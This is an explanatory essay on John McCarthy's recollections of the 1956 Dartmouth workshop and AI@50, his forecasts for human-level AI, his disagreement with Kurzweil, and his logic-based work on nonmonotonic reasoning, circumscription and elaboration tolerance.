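# John McCarthy at AI@50 and in his late interviews: why human-level AI was late and what it still lacked

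## The 1956 Dartmouth workshop as McCarthy remembered it

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was the American mathematician and computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name. He chose the name in 1955, while an assistant professor at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, for a workshop the following summer that many people consider the start of the field. He later invented the programming language Lisp and made key early proposals for time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. At Stanford University he spent decades trying to use mathematical logic to give computers common sense.

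On 13–15 July 2006 Dartmouth held a conference, AI@50, for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary. Five of the 1956 participants returned: McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Trenchard More, Oliver Selfridge and Ray Solomonoff. The printed programme (Dartmouth College, 2006) lists McCarthy's "What Was Expected, What We Did, and AI Today" as the first talk, at nine on Thursday morning after the opening remarks. That evening all five shared their memories of 1956 at a reception. The student newspaper, The Dartmouth, reported in *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* that the conference had more than 40 presentations, most of them about the future, and $200,000 in support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

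No transcript of McCarthy's talk is known, but he discussed the same subject elsewhere that year. *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006) contains notes Chao and Aggarwal took when he spoke to fellows of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence on 16 July, the day after AI@50 closed. McCarthy wrote a fuller account in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, a web page dated 30 October 2006.

### The terms he used

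McCarthy measured the field against human-level AI, his term for a machine with the general abilities of a human. McCarthy (2004) recalled in a set of slides that all the early workers had aimed for human-level AI, and that AI as an industrial technology with limited aims began only in the 1970s. Even champion chess programs fall short by his measure; he wrote in 2006 that they do not know that they are chess programs.

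Machines lack common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts about objects, actions, people and purposes that humans use without formal teaching. James Moor, the Dartmouth philosopher who directed AI@50, gave The Dartmouth the example of telling a machine that something is a stairway, "but it doesn't think about going up or down". McCarthy wanted to supply such knowledge through logical AI, in which a program stores facts as sentences of mathematical logic and decides what to do by reasoning from them. The standard choice is first-order logic, which has "for all", "there exists" and statements about objects and their relations. In this logic, "every stairway joins two floors" becomes "for all x, if x is a stairway, then there exist two different floors y and z such that x joins y to z". A program that also stores the sentence "this is a stairway" can then derive that there is another floor to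 go to.

The other old approach starts from the brain and uses neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn the strengths of their connections from data. Minsky had built an early one in hardware with Dean Edmonds while he was a student at Harvard. McCarthy thought that AI research had split, perhaps even before 1956, between imitating the nervous system and an engineering approach that starts from the problems anything with goals faces in the world. He took the engineering approach but called it silly to propose abandoning either.

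### What the organisers hoped for in 1955

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study by ten men. The colleagues were Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed the IBM 701 computer, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The four conjectured that learning, like every other feature of intelligence, could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they expected a well-chosen group to make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a single summer. They thought the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate much of the brain's higher work, but that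 the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

Each organiser added a statement of his own plans. McCarthy wanted to study the relation of language to intelligence. He argued that trial and error applied directly to sensation and movement would not lead to very complicated behaviour. The human mind seemed to do its trial and error at a higher level, using language to form conjectures and test them. English had properties that no formal language yet had: arguments in it can be short, and its users can set up other languages inside it, refer to themselves and to their own progress on a problem, and conjecture as well as prove. In a plan already recognisable as logical AI, he hoped to formulate an artificial language with these properties and with notions such as physical object and event, and to use it to program a machine to learn to play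 games well.

A bolder sentence from Minsky's statement is often attributed to McCarthy. Hertog (2026), for example, writes in Dartmouth's alumni magazine that McCarthy hoped to have a model of a thinking machine "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer" by the summer of 1956. Minsky had in mind a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions inside the model before acting. McCarthy expected a great deal from the group, but his own plan was for a language, and he gave no date for a machine.

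The budget came to $13,500, although the listed items add up to $13,000. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, answered on 30 November 1955. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he offered $7,500 for five weeks, calling it "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach". McCarthy's later figures are slightly off. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, a draft recollection, McCarthy (1987) put the request at $15,000. In 2006 he wrote that the foundation had given half of what they asked, but the share was about 56 per cent.

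### The summer of 1956

McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for the workshop after being disappointed by *Automata Studies*, a volume of papers he had been collecting with Shannon. Shannon had insisted on a modest title, and few of the papers they received were about making machines behave intelligently. This time McCarthy therefore wanted "to nail the flag to the mast", as he put it in 1987 and again at AI@50. In *Oral History of John McCarthy* (Nilsson, 2007), he said he had a vague feeling of having heard the phrase "artificial intelligence" before but had never tracked it down.

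McCarthy recalled that participants came at different times and stayed for different lengths of time. Notes from 1956 support his account. In *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, Grace Solomonoff drew on the papers of her husband Ray and of Trenchard More. She dates the workshop from about 18 June to 17 August and finds that only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Ray's list of those who came has 20 entries, but daily sessions drew between three and about eight people, and four people attended during the whole fifth week.

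Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came for only a few days but were, in McCarthy's words, "the stars of the show". With Cliff Shaw they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". They compared its output with records of students doing the same exercises. The students were supposed to manipulate strings of symbols by the rules, without understanding the logic.

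McCarthy took the list structure from Newell and Simon. A list can contain other lists, so a program can store a sum as the word "plus" followed by the things to be added. The first word identifies the expression as a sum, so the program need not work out its grammar each time. McCarthy thought this a great idea but disliked IPL, the language in which Newell and Simon had used it. He wanted list processing in Fortran, IBM's new language for scientific computing. When Fortran turned out not to allow recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on the parts of a problem, he proposed Lisp in 1958.

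Minsky brought an idea for a program that would prove theorems in plane geometry. A theorem prover that searches blindly faces a combinatorial explosion, because each step opens many more and most lead nowhere. Minsky's program would keep a diagram and try to prove only statements that were true in it. If a possible proof needed two angles to be equal and they were clearly unequal in the diagram, the program would drop that proof without trying to show they were equal. Rochester took the idea back to IBM and gave it to a new employee, Herbert Gelernter, with McCarthy as consultant. Gelernter had a working prover by 1959.

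McCarthy's own contribution that summer was an objection to a chess program that Alex Bernstein of IBM was building. In response to Bernstein's description of it, McCarthy proposed the method now known as alpha-beta pruning. The first chess programs used minimax, which looks some moves ahead, scores every position reached, and then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks what is best for itself. People do not play like that. McCarthy explained to Nilsson that if a player considers a move and sees that the opponent could then capture the queen, the player normally does not ask what else the opponent might do, because the move is already bad enough to reject.

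Suppose the program has found one move that keeps the game level, with a score of 0, whatever the opponent does. It then considers a second move and finds that the first reply it examines loses the queen, for a score of −9. The opponent chooses the reply, so the second move is worth at most −9, and the program can skip the remaining replies because they could only lower that score. Alpha is the score the program has already secured, here 0, and beta is the highest score the opponent can already hold it to. Alpha-beta chooses the same move as minimax but can score far fewer positions. With 30 legal moves at every turn and a search four turns deep, minimax scores 810,000 final positions, while alpha-beta scores 1,799 if it tries the best moves first.

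Bernstein was unconvinced. It is unclear who deserves credit for the method, since Newell and Simon's chess program and Arthur Samuel's checkers program also contained some form of it. McCarthy drew a more general lesson from the episode, which Chao and Aggarwal recorded: "there are aspects of our own behavior that we fail to observe". Chess players prune all the time, but the people who wrote the first chess programs had not noticed this. That is a difficulty for the 1955 conjecture, because a feature of intelligence may be precisely describable in principle and still go undescribed for years if nobody notices it.

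McCarthy's ideas about putting common-sense knowledge into logic played no part in the workshop. He wrote in October 2006 that they were "still too ill formed" to present, and he did not have a paper ready until 1958. He added that he might have hoped for help from logicians if any had been there. He seems to have forgotten that Abraham Robinson, one of the leading logicians of the time, attended in the sixth week. According to the attendance records in Solomonoff, the two men were in the same room on two consecutive days. McCarthy did warn that he remembered well only the events that related to his own interests.

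### Why it fell short

McCarthy explained the workshop's shortfall several times over twenty years, with changing emphasis. In 1987 he stressed timing. The foundation's money came in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer, and with hindsight the organisers should have aimed for 1957. "There was no real joint work", he wrote. In his slides for July 2006 he gave a different kind of reason, that AI held more difficulties than anyone knew in 1956. That October he said there were three reasons but numbered only two. The first was the money. The second, "the main reason", was that the participants all had their own research agendas "and weren't much deflected from them". In September 2007 he told Nilsson that he had modelled the workshop on Defense Department summer studies, and that he had been "very much over optimistic" in thinking that a lot of smart people could make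 substantial progress in one summer.

Money looks like the weakest of these explanations. McCarthy believed in 1987 that the group had not spent all of the $7,500, and the workshop ran for about eight weeks, although the foundation had offered to pay for five. Scheduling can explain the thin attendance but not what happened among those who came. On 7 August McCarthy tried to interest the group in chess as a joint project, perhaps on an IBM 704 computer, and Ray Solomonoff wrote down the reactions. Selfridge and Rochester would go along without enthusiasm. Shannon doubted that chess had much to do with the problem, Samuel thought checkers would be as good, and Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted more interest in his geometry idea. No joint project followed, and better attendance would not have settled the matter, since Minsky and McCarthy were both there all summer. Notes made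 at the time therefore give good support to "the main reason" given in October 2006.

Separate agendas explain the lack of collaboration, but collaboration might not have produced the advance McCarthy wanted either. If everyone had agreed to work on chess, they would probably have produced a better chess program, which by his own later standard would have left human-level AI about as far off as before. The answers from the slides and from 2007, that the problem was much harder than the organisers supposed, explain that larger disappointment more convincingly.

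*In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype* defends the proposers, arguing that a sensible reader in 1955 would have concluded that AI was probably imminent, given who the proposers were and how fast computers were advancing on tasks that seemed hard. Some people close to the project were more careful. Morison wrote of "a great deal of hesitancy" at the foundation, and according to Ray Solomonoff's notes of 7 August, the engineer Julian Bigelow was not so optimistic about how good thinking machines could be in a few years.

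McCarthy wrote in October 2006 that the workshop's main product was the concept of artificial intelligence as a branch of science, which inspired many people to pursue the goal in their own ways. That July, he had said that the workshop's symbolic role in establishing the field mattered more than any result presented there, and that "I didn't expect this". The name also had practical effects. In 1958, he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner, who ran a large electronics laboratory at MIT, that they wanted to start an AI project. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that Wiesner received them "enthusiastically rather than with a blank stare". They asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch, and Wiesner offered six graduate students as well.

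He may even have understated the exchange of ideas. One day that summer Ray Solomonoff asked him how anyone could extrapolate a long sequence of symbols describing events in the world. The next day McCarthy asked him to imagine exploring an old house, opening a door and finding a computer that was printing out exactly his sequence and was about to print the next symbol. Wouldn't he bet that it would be right? Solomonoff later counted this among the sources of algorithmic probability, his theory of prediction, which gives the most weight to the shortest programs that reproduce the data. McCarthy doesn't mention the conversation in his own account of the summer. He does write that the breakthrough towards human-level AI he had hoped for did not come at Dartmouth, and that fifty years later he thought it still required new ideas.

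## Why the field was slow and when it would succeed: his answers of 2004 to 2006

McCarthy never doubted that human-level AI was possible. In his slides of March 2004 he asked whether we would ever reach it and answered "Sure". He reasoned that understanding intelligence is a difficult scientific problem, but that scientists have solved many of those, and that humans can make computers do anything humans can do. He found it harder to say why human-level AI had not happened already and when it would.

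### Obstacles nobody could see

A symposium titled "What Went Wrong and Why" met in the spring of 2006. McCarthy remarked that the organisers seemed to assume things could have been better without stating what would be better. In his view, achieving human-level AI would have been decisively better. He suspected that some people were disappointed because the AI companies hadn't made enough money.

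He set out his diagnosis in slides called "Human-level AI is harder than it seemed", which, judging by their title and subject, he probably made for that meeting. People estimate how long a problem will take from the obstacles they can see, but some obstacles appear only after earlier ones are cleared, so the estimate tends to be too short. The organisers of the 1956 workshop made this mistake when they put most of the blame on the programs of the day, because they could not account for ideas that nobody yet knew were missing.

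McCarthy included himself in the criticism. Nearly fifty years after his 1958 paper, *Programs with Common Sense*, he said that it had made promises nobody had kept. He had opened the paper by observing that researchers were programming computers to solve problems that demand high intelligence in humans, yet programs still could not do some verbal reasoning that almost anyone finds easy. He proposed to close this gap with a program that would hold everyday statements in a formal language and draw immediate conclusions from a list of them.

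Chess misled people in the same way. Open Philanthropy (2016), reviewing the history of AI forecasts, quotes a 1983 account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck in which the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. The review also repeats a claim by the roboticist Hans Moravec that McCarthy, when he started his Stanford project in 1963, aimed to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec thought a plausible goal for the time. If that is right, McCarthy's early estimate was badly wrong, but Moravec was writing in 1988 and a document from 1963 would be better evidence. By 2006 McCarthy was calling chess a "drosophila" for AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap and informative. The comparison implies that understanding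 chess would still leave much of AI to be worked out.

Later authors often sum up McCarthy's position with a sentence he may never have said: "AI was harder than we thought". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) is the usual reference for the claim that he said it at AI@50. The sentence is a fair paraphrase of his view, but the evidence that he said it is weak. It does not appear in the notes Chao and Aggarwal took the day after the conference or on the web page he wrote that October. He may have said it in the lecture hall, or someone may have reworked the title of his slides.

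### Committee science

Hidden obstacles explain why the first estimates were wrong, but McCarthy blamed the way researchers chose their work for how few people were looking for the missing ideas. Lack of money was "not the main problem", according to his slides. He thought too much of the effort went into short-term applications. He made a similar complaint in 2004, doubting that much of this research was on any path to human-level AI and adding that its researchers did not claim it was.

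In *From here to human-level AI* (2007), McCarthy wrote that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries had led many researchers to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that ruled out the original goal. Their redefinitions left parts of the task to humans. A designer decides in advance which facts can matter, and the program considers only those facts, as a chess program considers only positions and legal moves. The program may be very good, but the designer has done the part that requires common sense.

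McCarthy also wrote in 2004 that hundreds of research groups were pursuing ideas limited by remnants of behaviourism and positivism. Behaviourism confined psychology to observable behaviour, and positivism distrusts talk of anything beyond observation. McCarthy thought an intelligent system had to reason about the reality behind appearances. Behaviourism had dominated psychology in the 1950s, and at AI@50 he described the birth of AI as a counter-revolution against it, though he evidently thought the counter-revolution was incomplete.

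McCarthy called research on topics that committees recommend "committee science", and he parodied it using Einstein as his example. On 16 July 2006, he told the AAAI fellows that human-level AI was more likely to come from individuals doing basic research, and that none of his own work had been on a topic suggested by a committee. He wanted an agency to give young researchers individual five-year fellowships that required no progress reports. He thought one fellow in twenty would make a breakthrough.

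He gave no evidence for that figure. If it were right, and the fellows' chances were independent, a group of twenty would have about a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.95²⁰), which would be well worth the money. Minsky had made a similar argument at AI@50. He said that progress needed a few bright researchers following their own ideas instead of repeating what their advisers had done, and lamented that business and law were drawing such students away.

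Later history partly supports McCarthy. A fairly small number of academics kept working on neural networks when they were out of fashion, and today's leading systems descend from their work. But companies built those systems with large teams and very large computing budgets, so money became a large part of the solution even if it was not the main problem in 2006.

### Five years or five hundred

McCarthy was giving his best-known forecast by March 2002, when he replied to an essay by the inventor Ray Kurzweil on the website Edge (McCarthy and Sawyer 2002, *The Reality Club*). He agreed that human-level AI would come and would revolutionise society, but objected to putting a date on it, saying that fundamental conceptual advances had to come first. "Maybe we'll have it in five years, maybe it will take 500 years", he wrote, "although I doubt it will take that long." He shortened this to "Maybe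 5 years. Maybe 500 years" in the 2004 slides and used the same range in July 2006. In the 2007 paper he kept the range and added that he would "be inclined to bet on this 21st century".

At AI@50 someone asked the five veterans what AI would be like in fifty years. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. His answer is recorded as a paraphrase, but his bet on the century is in his own published words.

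McCarthy's refusal to give a date follows from his diagnosis of why the field was slow. To extrapolate a date, a forecaster needs either a list of the remaining steps or a quantity that rises steadily towards the goal. McCarthy had no such list. In October 2006 he wrote that there was "still not a well accepted plausible plan for reaching human-level AI". He didn't believe there was such a quantity either. In 2004 he asked whether AI had a Moore's law, like the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and answered "No". He thought it would not be enough to make computers a thousand times faster, build bigger neural networks, or add more facts of the same kind to Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common-sense knowledge.

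He compared the problem with genetics, where about a century passed between Mendel's experiments and the genetic code. Mendel published his work on peas in 1866, and biologists finished working out the code in 1966. The comparison shows well why dates are hard to set. A biologist in 1900 could not have listed the steps left to understanding heredity, because nobody knew that genes were made of DNA. Counting a century from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop gives 2056, but the comparison is much weaker as a forecast because it is a single case.

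Whether "five or five hundred" years is consistent with "likely by 2056" depends on how the probability is spread over the range. If every year from the fifth to the five-hundredth after 2006 is equally probable, the chance of success by 2056 is 45/495, or about 9 per cent, and "likely" is wrong. But people who give a range like this are usually unsure about the order of magnitude. Going from 5 to 50 years is a tenfold increase, as is going from 50 to 500. If both intervals get the same probability, the chance by 2056 is one half, and McCarthy's doubt about the far end would raise it slightly.

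His talk of missing ideas suggests another model, in which the decisive idea has the same chance of turning up each year. If there is an even chance of finding it within fifty years, the chance of finding it within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/50). That gives about a 7 per cent chance that it takes five years or less and one chance in a thousand that it takes more than 500. In this model, after ten years without the idea, the expected remaining wait is as long as it was at the start. Someone who thought this way could therefore reasonably give the same range in 2002, 2004, 2006 and 2007.

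So the two statements are compatible, but a range of 5 to 500 years excludes very little and is almost no help in planning. The judgement about 2056 is more useful because it could more easily turn out to be wrong.

### The dispute with Kurzweil

Kurzweil thought that the steady quantity existed. In *The Singularity*, the essay McCarthy answered in 2002, Kurzweil traced his interest in the future to his interest in being an inventor. In a talk on 15 July 2006, which Chao and Aggarwal also took down, he argued that timing is key to an invention's success and that inventors should therefore study technology trends. He claimed that we could be confident of having AI that could pass the Turing test within 25 years, by 2031. In that test, a judge converses in writing with a machine and tries to tell whether it is human.

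He began with an analogy from physics. The behaviour of a gas is predictable even though the path of a single molecule is not. Individual inventions may be just as unpredictable while the total power of information technology keeps doubling every year. When one way of making computers reaches its limit, another takes over, and he expected three-dimensional molecular computing to follow the shrinking of transistors. Critics pointed out that no exponential growth lasts forever, citing rabbits in Australia. He replied that the limits exist but are not very limiting.

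Kurzweil also answered the objection that speed alone produces no ideas, saying that they would come partly from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year too, and researchers had already simulated part of the cerebellum with more than 10,000 model neurons and 300,000 connections. He estimated that the human genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes. He concluded that the brain's initial design must be far simpler than the finished organ, and that people could understand it.

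McCarthy's talk the next day had an item headed "Kurzweil's blunder". The notes do not explain it, but his earlier remarks show where he disagreed with Kurzweil. At Kurzweil's rate, computing power would next grow a thousandfold in ten years, and McCarthy had already said that such an increase would not be enough. In 2004 he wrote that imitating the brain "should work eventually", though its proponents would need a more general approach. He saw no reason why the necessary understanding should arrive on a schedule. He was also irritated with Kurzweil, whom he had accused in 2002 of "cheerleading" while not working on the technical problems.

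McCarthy's other argument of 2002 was that progress was not accelerating, because the inventions of the nineteenth century had changed human life more than those of the twentieth. At the start of the nineteenth century it took an expedition to cross from the American states to the Pacific; by 1869 there was a railway. The same century brought the telegraph, anaesthesia, the germ theory of disease and electric light. He suggested that people would find a month without twentieth-century inventions much less stressful than a month without the earlier ones. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all progress speeds up by some general law, but it does little to rebut the narrower claim that mattered for AI, which was that computing was getting cheaper at a regular rate.

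### The other veterans and the poll

McCarthy's forecast for 2056 was among the more optimistic in the 1956 group. Selfridge expected computers to do more planning by then and to incorporate feelings, but not to reach human level. Trenchard More thought it very unlikely that machines would ever match human imagination, and hoped they would always remain under human control. Only Solomonoff was clearly more hopeful than McCarthy, saying that really smart machines were not far off. Many at the conference disagreed with Kurzweil's date.

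The audience seems to have been more sceptical still. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41 per cent of the participants polled said computers would take more than fifty years to be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", and another 41 per cent said they never would.

The poll is decent evidence that the mood in the room was cautious, but it is not a reliable measure of what experts believed. Nobody knows how many people answered, and the web page with the original results has disappeared. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who has studied AI forecasts, pointed out that many respondents were probably students, and that some may have taken the question to cover consciousness. Someone who read it that way could expect machines to do all human work by 2056 and still answer "never".

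### The forecasts in December 2026

Kurzweil's date for the Turing test has held up better than McCarthy would have expected, because a machine passed a recognisable version of the test six years before the deadline. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which judges held five-minute written conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. When the language model GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of human character, judges chose it over the real person in 73 per cent of its tests. It did much worse without those instructions, and an expert questioner with several hours would be harder to fool.

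The progress came from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of human text, not from copying the design of the brain from scans, the route Kurzweil had stressed. The growth in computing power he described was still essential, and he had mentioned the huge new databases on the internet in his talk. McCarthy was right that progress needed new ideas, but he gave too little weight to scale. Forecasters overlook difficulties, as the argument about visible obstacles holds, but they can also overlook ways around the difficulties they see. Language models, for example, acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge without anyone first writing it down in logic.

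Passing as human for five minutes is a much lower bar than McCarthy's human-level AI, so the judgement about 2056 remains open. Expert opinion has moved towards that judgement. In 2025 Katja Grace and colleagues published a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Taken together, the researchers gave an even chance that machines working unaided would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, nine years before the date at which McCarthy called human-level AI likely.

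The same survey supports his distrust of dates. A year earlier the estimate had been 2060, so it moved by thirteen years in about a year. When the researchers asked about the full automation of all occupations, which sounds nearly the same, the date respondents gave even odds was 2116. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined older forecasts, including the Dartmouth proposal and Kurzweil's, and judged expert opinion on AI timelines generally unreliable. The direction of the recent change is probably more informative than any single estimated year.

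### Whether to worry

At the fellows' discussion on 16 July 2006, an audience member said that many people found the grand idea of AI deeply threatening because nothing mechanical could have the dignity of a soul. Nilsson replied that such worries had always been around and that researchers should help people understand the work. Karen Spärck Jones, a pioneer of language processing and information retrieval, said that machines might be different from us and still be very powerful. Another speaker, apparently also an audience member, said that these were separate fears and that people should be "worried, apprehensive".

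McCarthy disagreed. He wanted people to think more precisely about what worried them, and said that they worried a lot about hypothetical things. He seems to have mentioned a 1970 suggestion that world leaders meet to decide about AI, and to have thought that was still premature. "The worriers should be encouraged to worry about something else", he concluded. The remark survives only in the notes of Chao and Aggarwal, which are compressed and in places garbled, so the exact wording is unreliable.

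If the notes have the sense right, the remark is hard to reconcile with his forecasts. He had said that human-level AI would revolutionise society and might be five years away. If so, some preparation in 2006 was hardly premature. His better point was that without a plausible plan for building such a machine, it was hard to say which of its dangers to prepare for. Solomonoff, who expected smart machines sooner, had been more specific at AI@50. He thought the danger was political, because computers gave individuals and governments a great deal of power that they could misuse.

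## What he thought logic still lacked

Later in the same discussion, after a question about public worries and the splintering of the field, McCarthy said, "I wish someone would say something technical." His own talk that day had included a short list of technical problems, which Chao and Aggarwal recorded as how to do nonmonotonic reasoning in general, three "classical problems" about actions, and the logical treatment of partly defined objects. On his web page that October, McCarthy added treating concepts and contexts as objects, and programs that reason about their own methods. Both lists begin with nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can make it necessary to withdraw a previously reasonable conclusion, and much of the rest depends on it.

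### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

In logic, a model of some premises is any arrangement of objects and relations that makes all the premises true. Suppose Tweety is a bird and all penguins are birds. Tweety could be a canary that flies in one model and a penguin that doesn't fly in another, so no valid proof can get from these premises to "Tweety flies". Conversely, Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 shows that any sentence true in every model of some first-order premises can be proved from them.

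McCarthy concluded that nobody can extend first-order logic by finding more sentences that follow from the premises, because the existing rules already prove them all. Any genuine extension must let a program infer sentences that are false in some models of the premises, so the program must sometimes be wrong. Nonmonotonic reasoning systems do this by inferring whatever is true in every model they treat as preferred.

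Preferred models also explain why a program might withdraw a conclusion when it is given a new fact. In ordinary logic a new premise can only remove models, so whatever was true in all of them is still true in all that remain. But a new premise may remove every preferred model. If a program prefers models in which Tweety is an ordinary bird, and is then told that Tweety is a penguin, it has to choose again from the remaining models, in which Tweety may not fly.

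The argument is correct, but it covers only extensions that draw more conclusions from the same first-order sentences. It doesn't rule out more expressive languages, and several of McCarthy's other proposals were for such languages.

### Circumscription and the birds

Circumscription was McCarthy's own way of choosing the preferred models: assume that as few things as possible are abnormal. In 1982 Minsky had challenged the advocates of logic to express the facts about which birds can fly. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, answered with a set of axioms, and his 2004 slides have a shorter version:

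1. Unless a thing is abnormal in aspect 1, it does not fly.
2. Birds are abnormal in aspect 1.
3. Unless a bird is abnormal in aspect 2, it flies.
4. Penguins are abnormal in aspect 2.
5. Unless a penguin is abnormal in aspect 3, it does not fly.

The program also needs to know that penguins are birds. McCarthy used numbered aspects because everything is abnormal in some way, and a bird that cannot fly should still count as normal in having feathers.

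These axioms are consistent with a flying dog and with a canary that never leaves the ground, but those possibilities require extra abnormalities.

| | Abnormal aspects if it flies | Abnormal aspects if it does not | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 and 2 | It flies |
| Penguin | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | It does not fly |
| Dog | 1 | none | It does not fly |

The canary is abnormal in aspect 1 whatever it does, because it is a bird. If it doesn't fly, axiom 3 makes it abnormal in aspect 2 as well. In every row one set of abnormalities contains the other, and circumscription picks the smaller. The result is that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not penguins:

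flies(x) ≡ bird(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x)

For the formal definition, let A(ab, flies) be all the axioms together. The program minimises "ab", which says what is abnormal, and may change "flies" along the way, while "bird" and "penguin" stay constant. Write ab′ < ab when everything abnormal under ab′ is also abnormal under ab, but not the other way round. For this example, the general definition that McCarthy gave in his slides amounts to:

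A(ab, flies) ∧ ¬∃ab′ ∃flies′ (ab′ < ab ∧ A(ab′, flies′))

In words, the axioms are true, and no other choice of which things are abnormal and which things fly would satisfy them with a strictly smaller set of abnormal things.

A program's conclusions depend on which terms stay constant. McCarthy pointed out that if the program may also change which things are birds and penguins, it can get rid of every abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. If "penguin" stays constant, a program told only that Tweety is a bird cannot conclude that Tweety flies, because it may not assume that Tweety isn't a penguin. If "penguin" may vary and "bird" may not, the program gets the expected answer about Tweety, but it also concludes that the only penguins are the ones it has been told about.

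### Why the general method was missing

Someone therefore has to tell the program what to minimise and what to vary. In 1984 McCarthy suggested keeping such instructions in a "policy" database, an idea he called "admittedly somewhat unsatisfactory". In 2006 he wrote that a sufficiently general way to do nonmonotonic reasoning was "still undiscovered". Repeating his complaint about redefined AI, he said that in practice the human designer often chose the preferred interpretations for one subject and left the computer only the ordinary, monotonic reasoning.

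Even sensible instructions can lead to the wrong model. The best-known example came from Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale in 1986. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. Facts normally persist, so a loaded gun stays loaded and a living man stays alive, but firing a loaded gun at someone kills him. The expected model has one abnormality, the man's death. In another model, the only abnormality is that the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, so the man survives. Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so circumscription cannot choose between the two models.

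One repair is to prefer models in which abnormal events happen as late as possible, which keeps the gun loaded. McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, accepted that this works for predicting the future from the present, but objected that it doesn't allow premises about the future. He had once hoped that simple theories of abnormality would be enough for all the uses he had in mind. "That didn't work out when I tried it", he wrote in his 2007 paper, although he still expected one common mechanism to work.

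The gun story is a case of the frame problem, one of the three classical problems on his July list. The frame problem is how to avoid stating everything that an event leaves unchanged. With 50 kinds of action and 200 facts that might change, a program could need nearly 10,000 sentences, such as one stating that painting a door does not move it. The qualification problem is how to avoid listing every precondition of an action. An airline passenger must have a ticket and be wearing clothes, but no travel agent mentions the clothes. The ramification problem is how to handle side effects. For example, carrying a bag across a room also moves whatever is in the bag.

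In his 2004 slides, McCarthy called all three "identified and significantly solved" in the situation calculus, his 1960s formalism in which each event turns one snapshot of the world into another. Yet he was still listing them two years later, probably because the solutions worked best for one event at a time. In the 2004 slides he also described the extensions to simultaneous and continuous events, both common in everyday life, as "still not entirely satisfactory".

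### Adding a fact without brain surgery

Elaboration tolerance is the ability of a set of facts to take in new information without a person having to redesign it. McCarthy studied it through an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. The computer scientist Saul Amarel represented each state by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, and a student's program can quickly find the solution in 11 crossings.

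McCarthy then changed the story in about twenty ways. In one version there is an oar on each bank, and the boat needs one oar to carry one person and two to carry two. People understand this change at once, but Amarel's three numbers cannot represent oars, so a programmer must start again. Another version has four missionaries and four cannibals, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. It becomes solvable again if one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water.

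Writing the puzzle in logic did not solve the problem. One of McCarthy's own axioms required a crossing party to have one or two members. To let Jesus walk alongside, McCarthy had to change that axiom to exclude Jesus from the count, which meant knowing how it was written. He called this "education by brain surgery". He wanted to be able to add a sentence without changing the rest, as people do in English.

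He thought this required nonmonotonic reasoning. A solver who hears nothing about oars or a bridge assumes that the boat is usable and that there is no bridge. In *Circumscription*, the web version of a 1980 paper, McCarthy (1996) described such conclusions as conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones. When someone mentions the oars, the solver has to give up the conjecture but should keep everything else.

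### Mount Everest, Holmes and Mike's telephone

McCarthy also wanted logic to handle objects that have no exact definition. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, but it is definitely true that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed it in 1953. In his glossary *A Lot of Concepts* he distinguished two ways of understanding this. The mountain may have an exact boundary that we only partly know, in which case a program needs only weak axioms that leave some rocks undecided. Or it may have no exact boundary, in which case we should not expect two geographers working separately to draw the same one. He wasn't sure whether theories of such objects would need any change to logic itself.

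Treating contexts as objects is a way to keep track of the assumptions behind a statement. The name "Holmes" refers to a judge in American legal history and a poet in American literary history, and a program that simply pooled the two sets of facts might treat them as one man. McCarthy gave each context a name, so that a sentence outside both could state that the Holmes of literary history was the father of the Holmes of legal history. In 2004 he remarked that the approach "hasn't been popular" and called this "too bad".

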